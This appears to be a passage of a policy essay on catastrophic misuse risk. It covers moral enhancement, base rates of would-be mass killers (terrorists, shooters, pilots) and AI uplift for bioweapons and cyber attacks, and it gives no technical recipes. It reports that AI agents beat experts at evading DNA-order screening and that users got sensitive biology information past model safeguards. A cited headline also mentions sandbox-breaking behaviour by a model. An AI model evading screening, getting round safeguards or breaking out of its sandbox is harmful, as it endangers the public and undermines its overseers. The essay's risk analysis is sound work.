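Persson and Savulescu argue that our moral feelings have not kept up with our technology. Human beings evolved in small groups, and we still care mostly about relatives and friends, think mostly about the near future, and feel little more for a million victims than for a few. Liberal states can't watch everybody without giving up much of what makes them liberal, although Persson and Savulescu think these states may have to accept more surveillance anyway. Moral education works slowly. They conclude that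 we urgently need research into biomedical ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, in addition to education.

The science is at an early stage. In a 2010 experiment, Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers citalopram, a common antidepressant, and found them less willing to approve of harming one person to save several others. Carsten de Dreu and colleagues found that oxytocin, a hormone linked to bonding, made people favour their own group. Neither result comes close to showing that a drug would make a potential mass killer give up. Greater loyalty to their own group could easily make some killers worse.

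### Freedom, refusal and the wrong recruits

John Harris, a British bioethicist, objected in 2011 that moral enhancement could take away our freedom to do wrong. He quoted Milton's God, who made human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". In Harris's view, a person who can't choose evil deserves no credit for doing good. He would rather improve reasoning and education, so that people understand what they ought to do but remain free not to do it.

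Persson and Savulescu reply that kind people are not less free than cruel ones. Most of us couldn't bring ourselves to torture a child, and we don't think this makes us less free. If a treatment gave a callous man ordinary sympathy, he would still act for reasons, and his reasons would be better. Their reply seems right for a treatment that strengthens sympathy, but not for one that makes certain acts impossible.

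They defend that possibility too. In their "God Machine" thought experiment, a computer monitors everyone's brain and intervenes only when someone is about to decide to commit a terrible crime, changing his mind without his noticing. They accept that this takes away some freedom, but argue that preventing murder may be worth it. However, the God Machine is a form of interception, so it would have all the dangers of Bostrom's surveillance system and raise the same question of who controls it.

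A more practical objection is that the people who most need moral enhancement are the least likely to want it. If 90 per cent of the public accepts a perfectly effective treatment, but only 10 per cent of a minority of 8,000 people who cannot be deterred do, 7,200 dangerous people remain. Persson and Savulescu saw this problem in 2008 and suggested that safe moral enhancements should be compulsory, like education or fluoride in the water.

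Making moral enhancement compulsory brings back the difficulty it was supposed to avoid, because a government would have to treat everyone, including people in hiding and people in countries that refuse. A state able to do that could probably intercept their attacks as well. Treating children would reach some future attackers before they could object, but it would take a generation, and a closed sect might keep its children away. Persson and Savulescu's case for moral enhancement is stronger for climate change, where improving most people would be enough. A kinder majority could still help prevent mass murder indirectly, by paying for defences or noticing a troubled neighbour.

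Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies people who might want to destroy humanity, argued in 2017 that moral enhancement might reduce the threat from some malicious people but increase it from others who believe they are doing good. Someone who wants to end human life to save other species, or to end suffering, might become more determined if a drug strengthened their compassion or sense of justice. Torres concludes that moral enhancement should either be compulsory or not be available to the public at all.

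Defenders can answer that a treatment that makes someone kill is not a *moral* enhancement, because moral improvement includes better judgement about what compassion requires. That is true by definition, but drugs act on feelings and impulses, and nobody knows how to make one that corrects a terrible belief. Torres's objection therefore still applies to any treatment we can currently imagine.

### Schools, professions and the weapons taboo

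Ordinary teaching can change violent behaviour. In randomised trials in Chicago, a programme called Becoming a Man taught teenage boys to slow down and reconsider their first reaction in a conflict. Sara Heller and colleagues reported in 2017 that it cut arrests for violent crime by 45 to 50 per cent while it ran, although this effect did not clearly last. But the programme targets impulsive violence, so it may not work on someone who spends months preparing a mass killing and has already had time to reconsider.

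Biological weapons are also taboo, and international law supports the taboo. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned their use in war, and the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans making or keeping them. Esvelt thinks the convention has created strong norms, which governments could reinforce by promising to treat anyone who threatens to start a pandemic as an enemy of all humankind. That promise is partly a threat, but the taboo can stop scientists even when nobody would find out, if work on these weapons disgusts them.

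Moral norms against biological weapons have a mixed record. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, so its leaders evidently feared being caught more than they shared the taboo. Seiichi Endo, a virologist with graduate training, led Aum Shinrikyo's biological work, but professional ethics probably kept many better scientists from helping groups like his. AI that could do those scientists' work would weaken this protection.

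Motives are easier to influence while few people have the means to cause a catastrophe. The background checks that Bostrom suggests for some laboratories would select people with good motives without changing anyone's motives.

### What halving the undeterrable minority would achieve

Even if some combination of education, treatment and taboo halved the number of undeterrable people, Bostrom thinks the risk of devastation from an "easy nukes" technology would fall by only about 5 or 10 per cent. In Sotos's model, halving each actor's yearly chance of acting, P, doubles the median survival time.

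Bostrom's estimate comes from uncertainty about how destructive the technology would be. One attacker would be enough if a single person could kill everyone, but devastation might take hundreds if each could destroy one city. He treats the number of attackers needed as roughly equally likely to fall within each order of magnitude, such as 1 to 10 or 100 to 1,000.

His reasoning can be put into numbers. Suppose 8,000 people are undeterrable and all of them would use the technology. Civilisation is then devastated whenever the number needed is 8,000 or less, a range that covers 3.9 orders of magnitude. Halving the minority helps only if the number needed lies between 4,000 and 8,000, which is 0.3 of an order of magnitude. The proportion of the risk removed is

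log 2 / log 8,000 ≈ 0.3 / 3.9 ≈ 8 per cent

Halving the number of undeterrable people would remove a third of the risk if there were only eight of them, 10 per cent if there were 1,000, and 5 per cent if there were a million. Bostrom's low figure therefore depends on the minority being large. The figure also measures only whether devastation happens, so it leaves out the thousands of cities that would survive if half the attackers never attacked.

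Sotos assumes that one success always ends civilisation, and halving the minority would still leave thousands of people. Halving it nevertheless looks more useful in his model because his actors rarely act. With 30,000 of them, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, halving that chance lengthens the average wait from 33 years to 67.

The benefit also depends on how far ahead one looks:

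| Period | Risk of catastrophe | Risk with P halved | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 26% | 14% | 46% |
| 100 years | 95% | 78% | 18% |
| 200 years | 99.8% | 95% | 5% |

Over a decade, halving P removes almost half the risk. Over two centuries it removes only about 5 per cent, as little as in Bostrom's estimate, because a catastrophe becomes nearly certain either way. Bostrom asks whether civilisation would be devastated at all if nothing else changed, while Sotos's median measures how long it would last. A few extra decades may be enough to finish the filters and lamps, so a change in motives could be worth far more alongside better defences than alone.

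The two models also make different assumptions about how people behave once they have the means. Bostrom assumes that the undeterrable minority would attack if they could, so the outcome depends on whether there are enough of them. Sotos assumes that everyone has a small chance of attacking each year, though he notes that a single capable actor who is certain to act brings the median survival time to zero. Halving the number of potential attackers would delay disaster very little if thousands of them would attack as soon as they were able, but it could gain decades if most of them would hesitate, fail or lose interest.

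## How many people would try to cause mass death

The one-in-a-million yearly chance that a capable person acts is an assumption from a 2018 paper by Sotos. He also tried one in ten million and one in a billion, though he suspected that human nature might make the lowest figure impossible. With 30,000 capable people, the average wait for a catastrophe is 33 years at one in a million, 333 years at one in ten million, and about 33,000 years at one in a billion.

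### Pinker's case for optimism

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives the best-known argument that few people would try to cause mass death. In *Enlightenment now*, Pinker (2018) starts with the proportion of people who want to commit mass murder. Only some of that "genocidal sliver" could make an effective weapon, only some of their schemes would work, and only some of those would end civilisation instead of causing a disaster "after which life goes on".

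Multiplying several small fractions gives a tiny one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80,000 people want to commit mass murder, one in 1,000 of them is competent, and one in ten competent plotters succeeds. If one in ten of the resulting eight successful attacks ruins civilisation, the expected number of ruinous attacks is 0.8.

Pinker argues that the first fraction is small because, if many people were eager for senseless destruction, every city would have bombings, shootings and sabotage every day. This is a strong point, because nearly everyone has long had some easy way to kill a dozen strangers, and hardly anyone uses it. On competence, he thinks a lone evil genius rarely achieves a technological feat, and that mishaps, incompetence, defectors and surveillance tend to stop complicated plots.

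Only part of Pinker's argument bears on Sotos's P, the chance that someone who already has the means will act. Competence affects the number of capable actors, and the chance that civilisation survives an attack depends largely on its defences. Combining a low estimate of the number of capable actors with Pinker's whole chain of fractions therefore counts the rarity of competence twice.

Pinker also distrusts probabilities for disasters that have never happened, calling them "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". He thinks these estimates tend to be too high because people take prophets of doom more seriously than optimists. He may be right, but his objection to subjective probabilities applies equally to a confident estimate that the risk is tiny.

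In *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* (2017), the security technologist Bruce Schneier responds to Pinker's evidence of declining violence by pointing out that technology has increased the damage a single attacker can do. If the share of people who attack halves but each can do ten times as much damage, expected harm is five times as large.

### Who might want it

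Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal for many years, worries most about a deranged loner with training in biotechnology who thinks there are too many people and doesn't care which of them die. In a joint article with Steven Pinker (Rees 2021, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*), he accepts that governments and terrorists with specific aims will hesitate to release a germ that nobody can control. Pinker replies that the odds are against such a loner succeeding, and Rees replies that one success would be too many if the damage spread worldwide.

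Torres (2016) complains in *Agential Risks* that researchers have studied dangerous tools in detail but neglected the people who might use them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) describes Torres's main types of malicious human agent. Apocalyptic terrorists believe the world must be destroyed to be saved. Some future ecoterrorists might see human extinction as the only way to save the biosphere. "Idiosyncratic" agents, such as school shooters, simply want to kill as many people as possible before they die.

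Torres's test for such people is whether they would press a button that destroyed the world. Most conventional terrorists presumably would not, since those fighting for a homeland, for example, want people to live in it. A later chapter by Torres, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, sorts agents by goal: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off a worldwide or apocalyptic war, or causing extinction. The button test would miss someone who wants to kill half of humanity to make room for the rest, though that person would be about as dangerous as someone who would press it.

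These types show that the motive exists, but not how common it is. Ćirković makes a related complaint that Bostrom says little about who belongs to his "apocalyptic residual". Ćirković warns against imagining a fixed list of villains, because people join and leave the group as their lives change. That point is sound, but he also claims that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the group, and he has no data for this. He illustrates the claim with the Chinese novel that gave the Ye Wenjie effect its name, but one of the novel's two main conspirators is an American billionaire radicalised by ecological ideas. The two best-documented attempts by skilled people to use biological weapons outside war also came from democracies, Japan and the United States.

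### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Rees offered a bet on the website Long Bets that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. People who needed hospital treatment could count as casualties. He expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. Pinker took the bet in 2017, with $400 to go to charity.

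Covid-19 caused well over a million casualties, but the bet excluded natural pandemics. In January 2021 most experts thought the virus had come from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. He and Rees agreed that they couldn't rule out a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan, and put off settling the bet. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, who favours the leak theory, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 listed public health agencies judged a leak more likely than not.

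In *Betting men*, a letter published that December, Pinker (2024) treated the bet as won but accepted that this did not settle the scientific question. No two agencies on the list are known to have made the required statement before the deadline. Yet Pinker had told Ridley that he put the probability of a leak at 60 per cent, which meant he thought Rees had probably been right, and Rees had also come to think a leak was more likely.

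The bet is poor evidence about malice whichever of them was right, because a lab leak would have been an accident. Still, no terrorist caused a million casualties with a germ before 2021, which is more reassuring if Rees was right that thousands of people were capable of it.

### What terrorists and mass shooters have aimed at

The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970, and about half of them killed nobody. The attacks of September 11, which killed nearly 3,000 people, remain the deadliest. Brian Jenkins, who later co-wrote the RAND study of deterrence, said in 1975 that terrorists wanted a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead. He revised this view after al-Qaeda showed that some groups wanted both.

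Biological attacks are a very small part of the record. Derrick Tin and colleagues found 33 in the database between 1970 and 2019. Together, these attacks killed nine people and injured 806. Most of the injured were diners whom members of the commune poisoned at the Oregon salad bars as part of a plan to keep voters at home during a county election.

Databases that record only deaths can understate how many people attackers meant to kill, though, because many attackers fail. The two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 shot and killed 13 people, but they had also planted bombs that they hoped would kill hundreds.

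The criminologists Jillian Peterson and James Densley studied 172 people who carried out public shootings that killed four or more victims in the United States between 1966 and 2019. About 70 per cent had been suicidal beforehand or intended to die in the attack. The criminologist Adam Lankford compared American suicide terrorists with rampage, workplace and school shooters. He found that the groups had struggled with much the same problems before they attacked, including isolation, family trouble and a recent crisis.

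Suicide attacks are more common worldwide. Researchers at the University of Chicago counted more than 5,000 between 1982 and 2016, averaging roughly ten deaths each. Lankford thinks many of the attackers were suicidal in the ordinary sense, while the political scientist Robert Pape argues that organisations use suicide attacks for strategic ends, such as driving out a foreign army. An attacker of the kind Pape describes is fighting for a people, so he probably would not press Torres's button.

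The shooters partly support Pinker's view of competence. Most were in an obvious crisis and used guns, which take little skill to obtain in the United States. A few murderers are both skilled and patient. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 patients over 23 years, and for most of that time nobody suspected him. His case shows that a skilled professional can hide malice, but it isn't an example of someone seeking mass death, because he killed his patients one at a time and wanted to go on practising.

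The American figures also give a rough estimate of how often people with the means to kill several strangers do so. About a fifth of the 167 shootings in Peterson and Densley's data took place in the last five years, or nearly seven a year. Around 75 million American adults owned a gun at the time. If every shooter was one of them, about one in 11 million owners committed such a shooting each year. The low rate is encouraging because hardly anyone screens gun owners for stability, although owning a gun does not give someone the power to kill millions.

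### Skilled people who tried

Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that attacked the Tokyo subway, had many of the advantages Pinker expects malicious people to lack. It had about 10,000 members in Japan, a lot of money, and several trained scientists willing to make weapons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war and taught that killing people could benefit the souls of those killed. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members, found that the sect had kept working on weapons for years despite repeated failures.

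The results fell far short of Asahara's ambitions. The sect's attempts to spread disease apparently harmed nobody. Its nerve gas killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen in Tokyo the next year. Both gas attacks had limited aims. The first targeted judges hearing a case against the sect, and the second was meant to disrupt a police investigation. Pinker can fairly cite Aum as evidence that mass killing is harder than it looks, but not as evidence that nobody with scientific training would join in. Better technical help might also have removed some of the obstacles that saved lives.

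Whoever sent the anthrax letters of 2001 had excellent material, but only 22 people fell ill, five of whom died. The letters to journalists told the reader to take penicillin, and the letters to two senators named the disease. These warnings suggest that the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible. The FBI believed that Bruce Ivins sent the letters to revive support for an anthrax vaccine he had worked on. If the FBI was right, a disturbed expert with a deadly germ used it for a limited purpose.

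Two cases can't establish a rate, but they suggest that among skilled people, willingness to kill strangers is more common than the wish to kill everyone. Which of these matters depends on the weapon. A germ that spreads by itself could kill millions even if the person who released it meant to kill far fewer.

### An estimate from airline pilots

Airline pilots come closer than any other large group to always being able to commit mass killing. Each can kill hundreds of people within minutes, so their record gives a rough idea of how often people with that ability use it. The estimate below is the author's own, not a published figure.

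From 1980 to 2024, pilots probably crashed passenger flights on purpose between three and eight times. Three cases are largely undisputed. In 1982 a mentally ill captain crashed a Japan Airlines jet short of the runway in Tokyo. In 2013 the captain of a Mozambican airliner flew it into the ground in Namibia. In 2015 a Germanwings first officer locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain in the French Alps.

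Official investigators blamed a pilot's actions for the crashes of Royal Air Maroc in 1994, SilkAir in 1997 and EgyptAir in 1999, but other officials or pilots' representatives disagreed. Two more cases are suspected. Malaysia Airlines flight 370 vanished in 2014, and in 2022 American officials told reporters that data from a China Eastern jet suggested someone in the cockpit had crashed it deliberately.

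The number of pilots is less certain. CAE, a pilot training company, counted about 290,000 working for airlines in 2017. If there were roughly 100,000 in 1980, 200,000 is a reasonable average over the 45-year period, which gives nine million pilot-years.

| Crashes counted | Number | Yearly chance per pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Little disputed | 3 | 1 in 3 million |
| Adding those that official investigators blamed on a pilot | 6 | 1 in 1.5 million |
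| Adding the two suspected cases | 8 | 1 in 1.1 million |

The result is close to Sotos's one in a million, though partly by luck. With only six events, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 4 million to one in 700,000 through chance alone. A 25% error in the number of pilots would matter less than that.

The pilots' record also shows how strong internal restraint can be. In an anonymous survey that Harvard researchers published in 2016, 4 per cent of the airline pilots who answered reported recent suicidal thoughts. If that rate is typical, about 8,000 of the 200,000 pilots are having such thoughts at any time, yet on the middle count there is only one deliberate crash every seven or eight years. Very few suicidal pilots, even among those who go on to kill themselves, kill their passengers.

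There are several reasons not to apply the pilots' rate directly to people who could cause a catastrophe:

- Airlines and doctors screen pilots, and colleagues watch them. A group that included anyone with a capable AI model would have no such filter, so its rate could be higher.
- A crash kills hundreds of people, not millions. Some people who would do the first would recoil from the second, though a few might find it more attractive.
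- A pilot is already at the controls and needs only a few minutes. Someone who had to work for months would have time to recover, lose interest or confide in a friend.
- Most of these pilots seem to have wanted to die and not to have cared who died with them. That makes them a better guide to Torres's idiosyncratic agents than to his apocalyptic ones.
- One crash may encourage another. The Mozambican, Malaysian and Germanwings cases all fell within 16 months, although such a cluster could be chance.

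The count also leaves out people who learn to fly in order to kill. Four of the September 11 hijackers took flying lessons for that reason, and all four crashed the planes they seized. In Sotos's model, someone who acquires a dangerous skill in order to kill with it has a P of 1. If AI made such skills quick to acquire, people with that intent might make up a larger share of those who had them.

Rates among gun owners and pilots suggest that a capable person has roughly a one in ten million to one in a million chance of killing strangers on a large scale in a given year. The true figure for catastrophic acts could be above or below this range. At the pilots' middle rate, 30,000 capable people would produce one attempt every 50 years, and three million would produce two a year. Even at the gun owners' lower rate, 30,000 people would produce one attempt about every 370 years, and three million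 would produce one about every four years.

### Why the quiet record is weak evidence

Pinker argued on Long Bets that if a specific and extreme kind of event has never happened, it is unlikely to happen. This is a good rule when people have had plenty of opportunity to cause the event. Nobody had flown a hijacked airliner into a skyscraper before 2001, but this was weak evidence that nobody would, because few hijackers had been able to fly an airliner.

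How much a quiet record can show depends on the number of capable people multiplied by the years they have been capable. If n such person-years pass without an attack, the highest yearly chance that fits the record reasonably well comes from setting the probability of that silence at 5 per cent:

(1 − P)ⁿ = 0.05, so P ≈ 3/n

Ruling out an annual rate of one attempt per million people capable of causing mass death takes about three million person-years without an attempt, such as 30,000 capable people over a century. If only 1,000 people had been capable for 20 years and none had tried, that record would rule out only annual rates above about one in 7,000.

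The real number of capable people may have been even smaller. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* concludes that technical barriers currently make a lone attack with a pandemic virus very unlikely. If almost no one who wanted to start a pandemic could, we would have seen no such attack whether ten people wanted to or 10,000.

Records of attempts would narrow the range of estimates more than records of deaths, because failed attempts are evidence of the same motive as successful ones. Police, DNA companies and AI developers each see some of the failures. If they pooled their records, with enough detail to separate serious planning from fantasy, researchers could estimate how many people try before anyone succeeds. Interviews with captured plotters, like those with Aum's members, could show whether they wanted mass death or had a narrower aim.

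Researchers could also repeat the pilot estimate for other jobs that give one person control over strangers' lives, such as driving trains, giving anaesthesia and operating water systems. If the rates were similar in jobs with strict screening and jobs with almost none, screening would matter less than it seems to, and pilots would be a better guide to everyone else. Each estimate would need a count of the people who had the means and harmed nobody. There is almost no such count for biological weapons, because experts disagree about who has the means.

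## How far AI has widened the number of people who could

Experts disagree about who has the means to cause mass death partly because they disagree about how much of those means AI can supply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that renting a powerful AI model "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people", and that one of them will eventually use it to kill millions if there is an easy way to do so. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, which quotes him, also makes a point like Pinker's, that people who want to commit a biological attack seldom have the expertise and resources. How much AI changes this depends on how far a lack of knowledge is what holds them back.

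### What an attacker needs besides knowledge

A capable actor also needs hands-on skill, materials, equipment, money and time. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI helps a lot with research and planning, but that most of the later steps are physical. If a project has seven steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance that all seven work is about 0.8 per cent. Raising one step's chance to 90 per cent increases the overall chance to only about 1.4 per cent.

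Small improvements to every step would matter much more. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all seven would be 8 per cent, ten times the original figure. The calculation also assumes only one try at each step. With three independent tries at each, an attacker would have a 39 per cent chance of completing all seven, even at the original 50 per cent. He can therefore partly make up for poor skills with time and money, as long as he can keep buying materials without anyone noticing.

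How long the hands-on skills take to learn is disputed. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without a teacher, and a whole procedure in weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills, but Olvera thinks an attacker would also need the judgement that comes with years of practice.

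Machines can do some of the manual laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. The leading agents matched or beat human experts at the computer side of laboratory biology, and one model wrote and ran a procedure that a laboratory robot used to join pieces of DNA. But an attacker would have to buy a robot or pay a company that owns one, and the law can regulate that company like any other supplier.

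AI can't supply the materials, though it might help someone get them. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), AI agents outperformed the median expert at evading the screening of DNA orders. That result is worrying, even though it comes from a test rather than real purchases.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on practical skill comes from a summer 2025 experiment reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

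The participants worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, on tasks that represented the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and told participants what to achieve, but not how. Neither the staff who assessed the samples nor the analysts knew who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the difference could easily be due to chance.

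AI seems to have helped with parts of the work. About 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and did so about six days sooner on average. The researchers also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success, made no difference, or more than doubled it.

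If AI independently multiplied the chance of completing each of the three core tasks by 1.4, as in Olvera's chain of steps, people would be 2.7 times as likely to complete all three. The statistical model's estimate was 1.3. One likely reason is that AI gave little help with one of the tasks. Another is that people who succeed at one task would often have succeeded at the others anyway.

The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the much lower rates they observed, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also provided the laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into a single project, so we can't infer from the result how many novices could do everything themselves.

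The five people who completed the core tasks without AI had almost no experience, worked part-time for eight weeks, and used ordinary web pages and videos. If even a few per cent of beginners can do this, much of our protection must come from the requirements that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

### Why tests of knowledge suggest a larger effect

The trial's results surprised people who had seen how well AI did on written tests. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish. In a post for METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's authors reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk afterwards.

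The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the written tests that had raised concern, contains 322 questions about laboratory work in virology, many of them about why an experiment has failed. SecureBio gave leading experts portions of it in 2025, and they averaged 22 per cent. By May 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with AI had scored 28 per cent, and the latest models on their own had scored between 55 and 61 per cent.

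*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, on biology tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

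These scores differ from the laboratory results partly because people don't get everything out of a model that it can do. Zhang found that models working alone often outperformed novices who were using them. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, probably because a video can show what careful handling looks like.

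The tests are also tidier than laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI says it made them because older tests use images and charts chosen for scientific papers, while people in a laboratory have to deal with failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) show in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice, as well as poor manual skill, was an obstacle in the trial. They reviewed the AI group's chat logs and notebooks for one of the core tasks, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a way of joining them before starting work at the bench. AI should be good at this choice, because it requires no manual skill.

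In the original analysis, 56 people requested the correct pieces and only 12 of them (21 per cent) succeeded, which made the hands-on work look very hard. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used them. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 successes out of 29 is 41 per cent.

If everyone who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, better advice could have prevented much of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better.

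### Newer models and people with some training

Despite these improvements, nobody had published a laboratory trial with 2026 models by early December 2026. The AI company Reflection says it has begun one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus but did no laboratory work. Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with an existing one, Kimi K3. This is a sensible way to judge what releasing Beam would add, but it doesn't measure uplift over the internet. If both models were very helpful to an attacker, the difference between them could still be small.

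A large effect in a future laboratory trial might not mean an equally large rise in risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that the chance of an outbreak caused by people would double if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They evidently expected other obstacles to offset much of the gain.

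Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that someone with basic university training in biology could gain more from AI, since he can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. He is also closer to being capable already, so he needs less help. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the company had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. This shows that a developer's concern is not limited to beginners, though it doesn't show that the scientists intended an attack. The METR post favors starting trials with experts soon, but predicts that they will be much harder to run, partly because expert teams are harder to recruit.

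### Developers' danger thresholds

Such trials take months, so AI developers can't wait for the results before deciding what safeguards a new model needs. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, describes the lower one, CB-1, as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model now reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. The earlier wording referred to helping teams that already had expert support. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, though the new wording looks harder to meet.

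Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached the lower threshold, CB-1, but not CB-2, and concluded the same about Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In its cheaper Sonnet line, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift to people who otherwise lacked the ability, but it now treats the successor, Sonnet 5.5, as having CB-1 capabilities.

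Anthropic has rated some models CB-1, even though AI made no clear difference in the laboratory trial to people much like those in the CB-1 definition. One possible reason is that the rated models are about a year newer than those in the trial. Another is that the rating is partly a precaution, because a company may choose to assume that a model is dangerous when its tests can no longer show that it isn't. So a CB-1 rating means that Anthropic is concerned enough to add safeguards, whether or not anyone has seen a science graduate succeed.

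Anthropic's tests for the higher threshold use experts. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, teams had 16 hours to complete a demanding research exercise on either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth metals. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Most participants said they could not have finished in time without Mythos. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos often overestimated how original its ideas were.

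Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Zvi, who writes a widely read blog on AI, agrees, but he complains that nobody knows what score would have changed the decision. This is a serious weakness, because a company that hasn't said in advance what would count as dangerous can keep deciding that each modest improvement isn't enough. MCNAIR, which reviewed the same decision for an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, points out that the decision depended on evaluations that need a lot of human labour.

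### Whether cyber attacks could cause mass death

In cyber attacks, the gap between knowing how to attack and being able to is much smaller, because an AI agent with an internet connection can do most of the work itself. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version did so in 6 of 10. The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so these scores don't measure how the model would do against a company that was watching for it.

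In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level on its scale of cyber danger. The public version refuses advanced requests for cyber attacks, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full capabilities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that lone individuals can now create attacks that would have been impossible a year earlier.

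The same skills help defenders. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own test the model found 89.6 per cent of 1,829 software flaws that others had already published. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said the model produced roughly twice the previous version's results when searching Firefox for flaws.

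More people can probably carry out serious cyber attacks than could a year ago, but these attacks have killed very few people so far. The NotPetya attack in 2017 caused billions of dollars of damage but no known deaths. In 2024, criminals disabled the computers of a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, and one of the hospital trusts later concluded that the disruption had contributed to a patient's death.

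A long power cut could be much worse. In February 2021, a winter storm cut off electricity to millions of Texans, some of them for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. A disaster that killed a million people would be about 4,000 times as deadly. To cause one, an attacker would probably have to keep power or water from much of a large country for weeks, despite engineers' efforts to restore them. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, staff restored it within hours by operating the switches manually.

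The gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people in 1984, gives some idea of what an attack on a single industrial site could do. Someone who caused similar leaks through a computer would need to do it at hundreds of sites to kill a million people. These sites use different equipment, and many have mechanical safeguards that software can't override.

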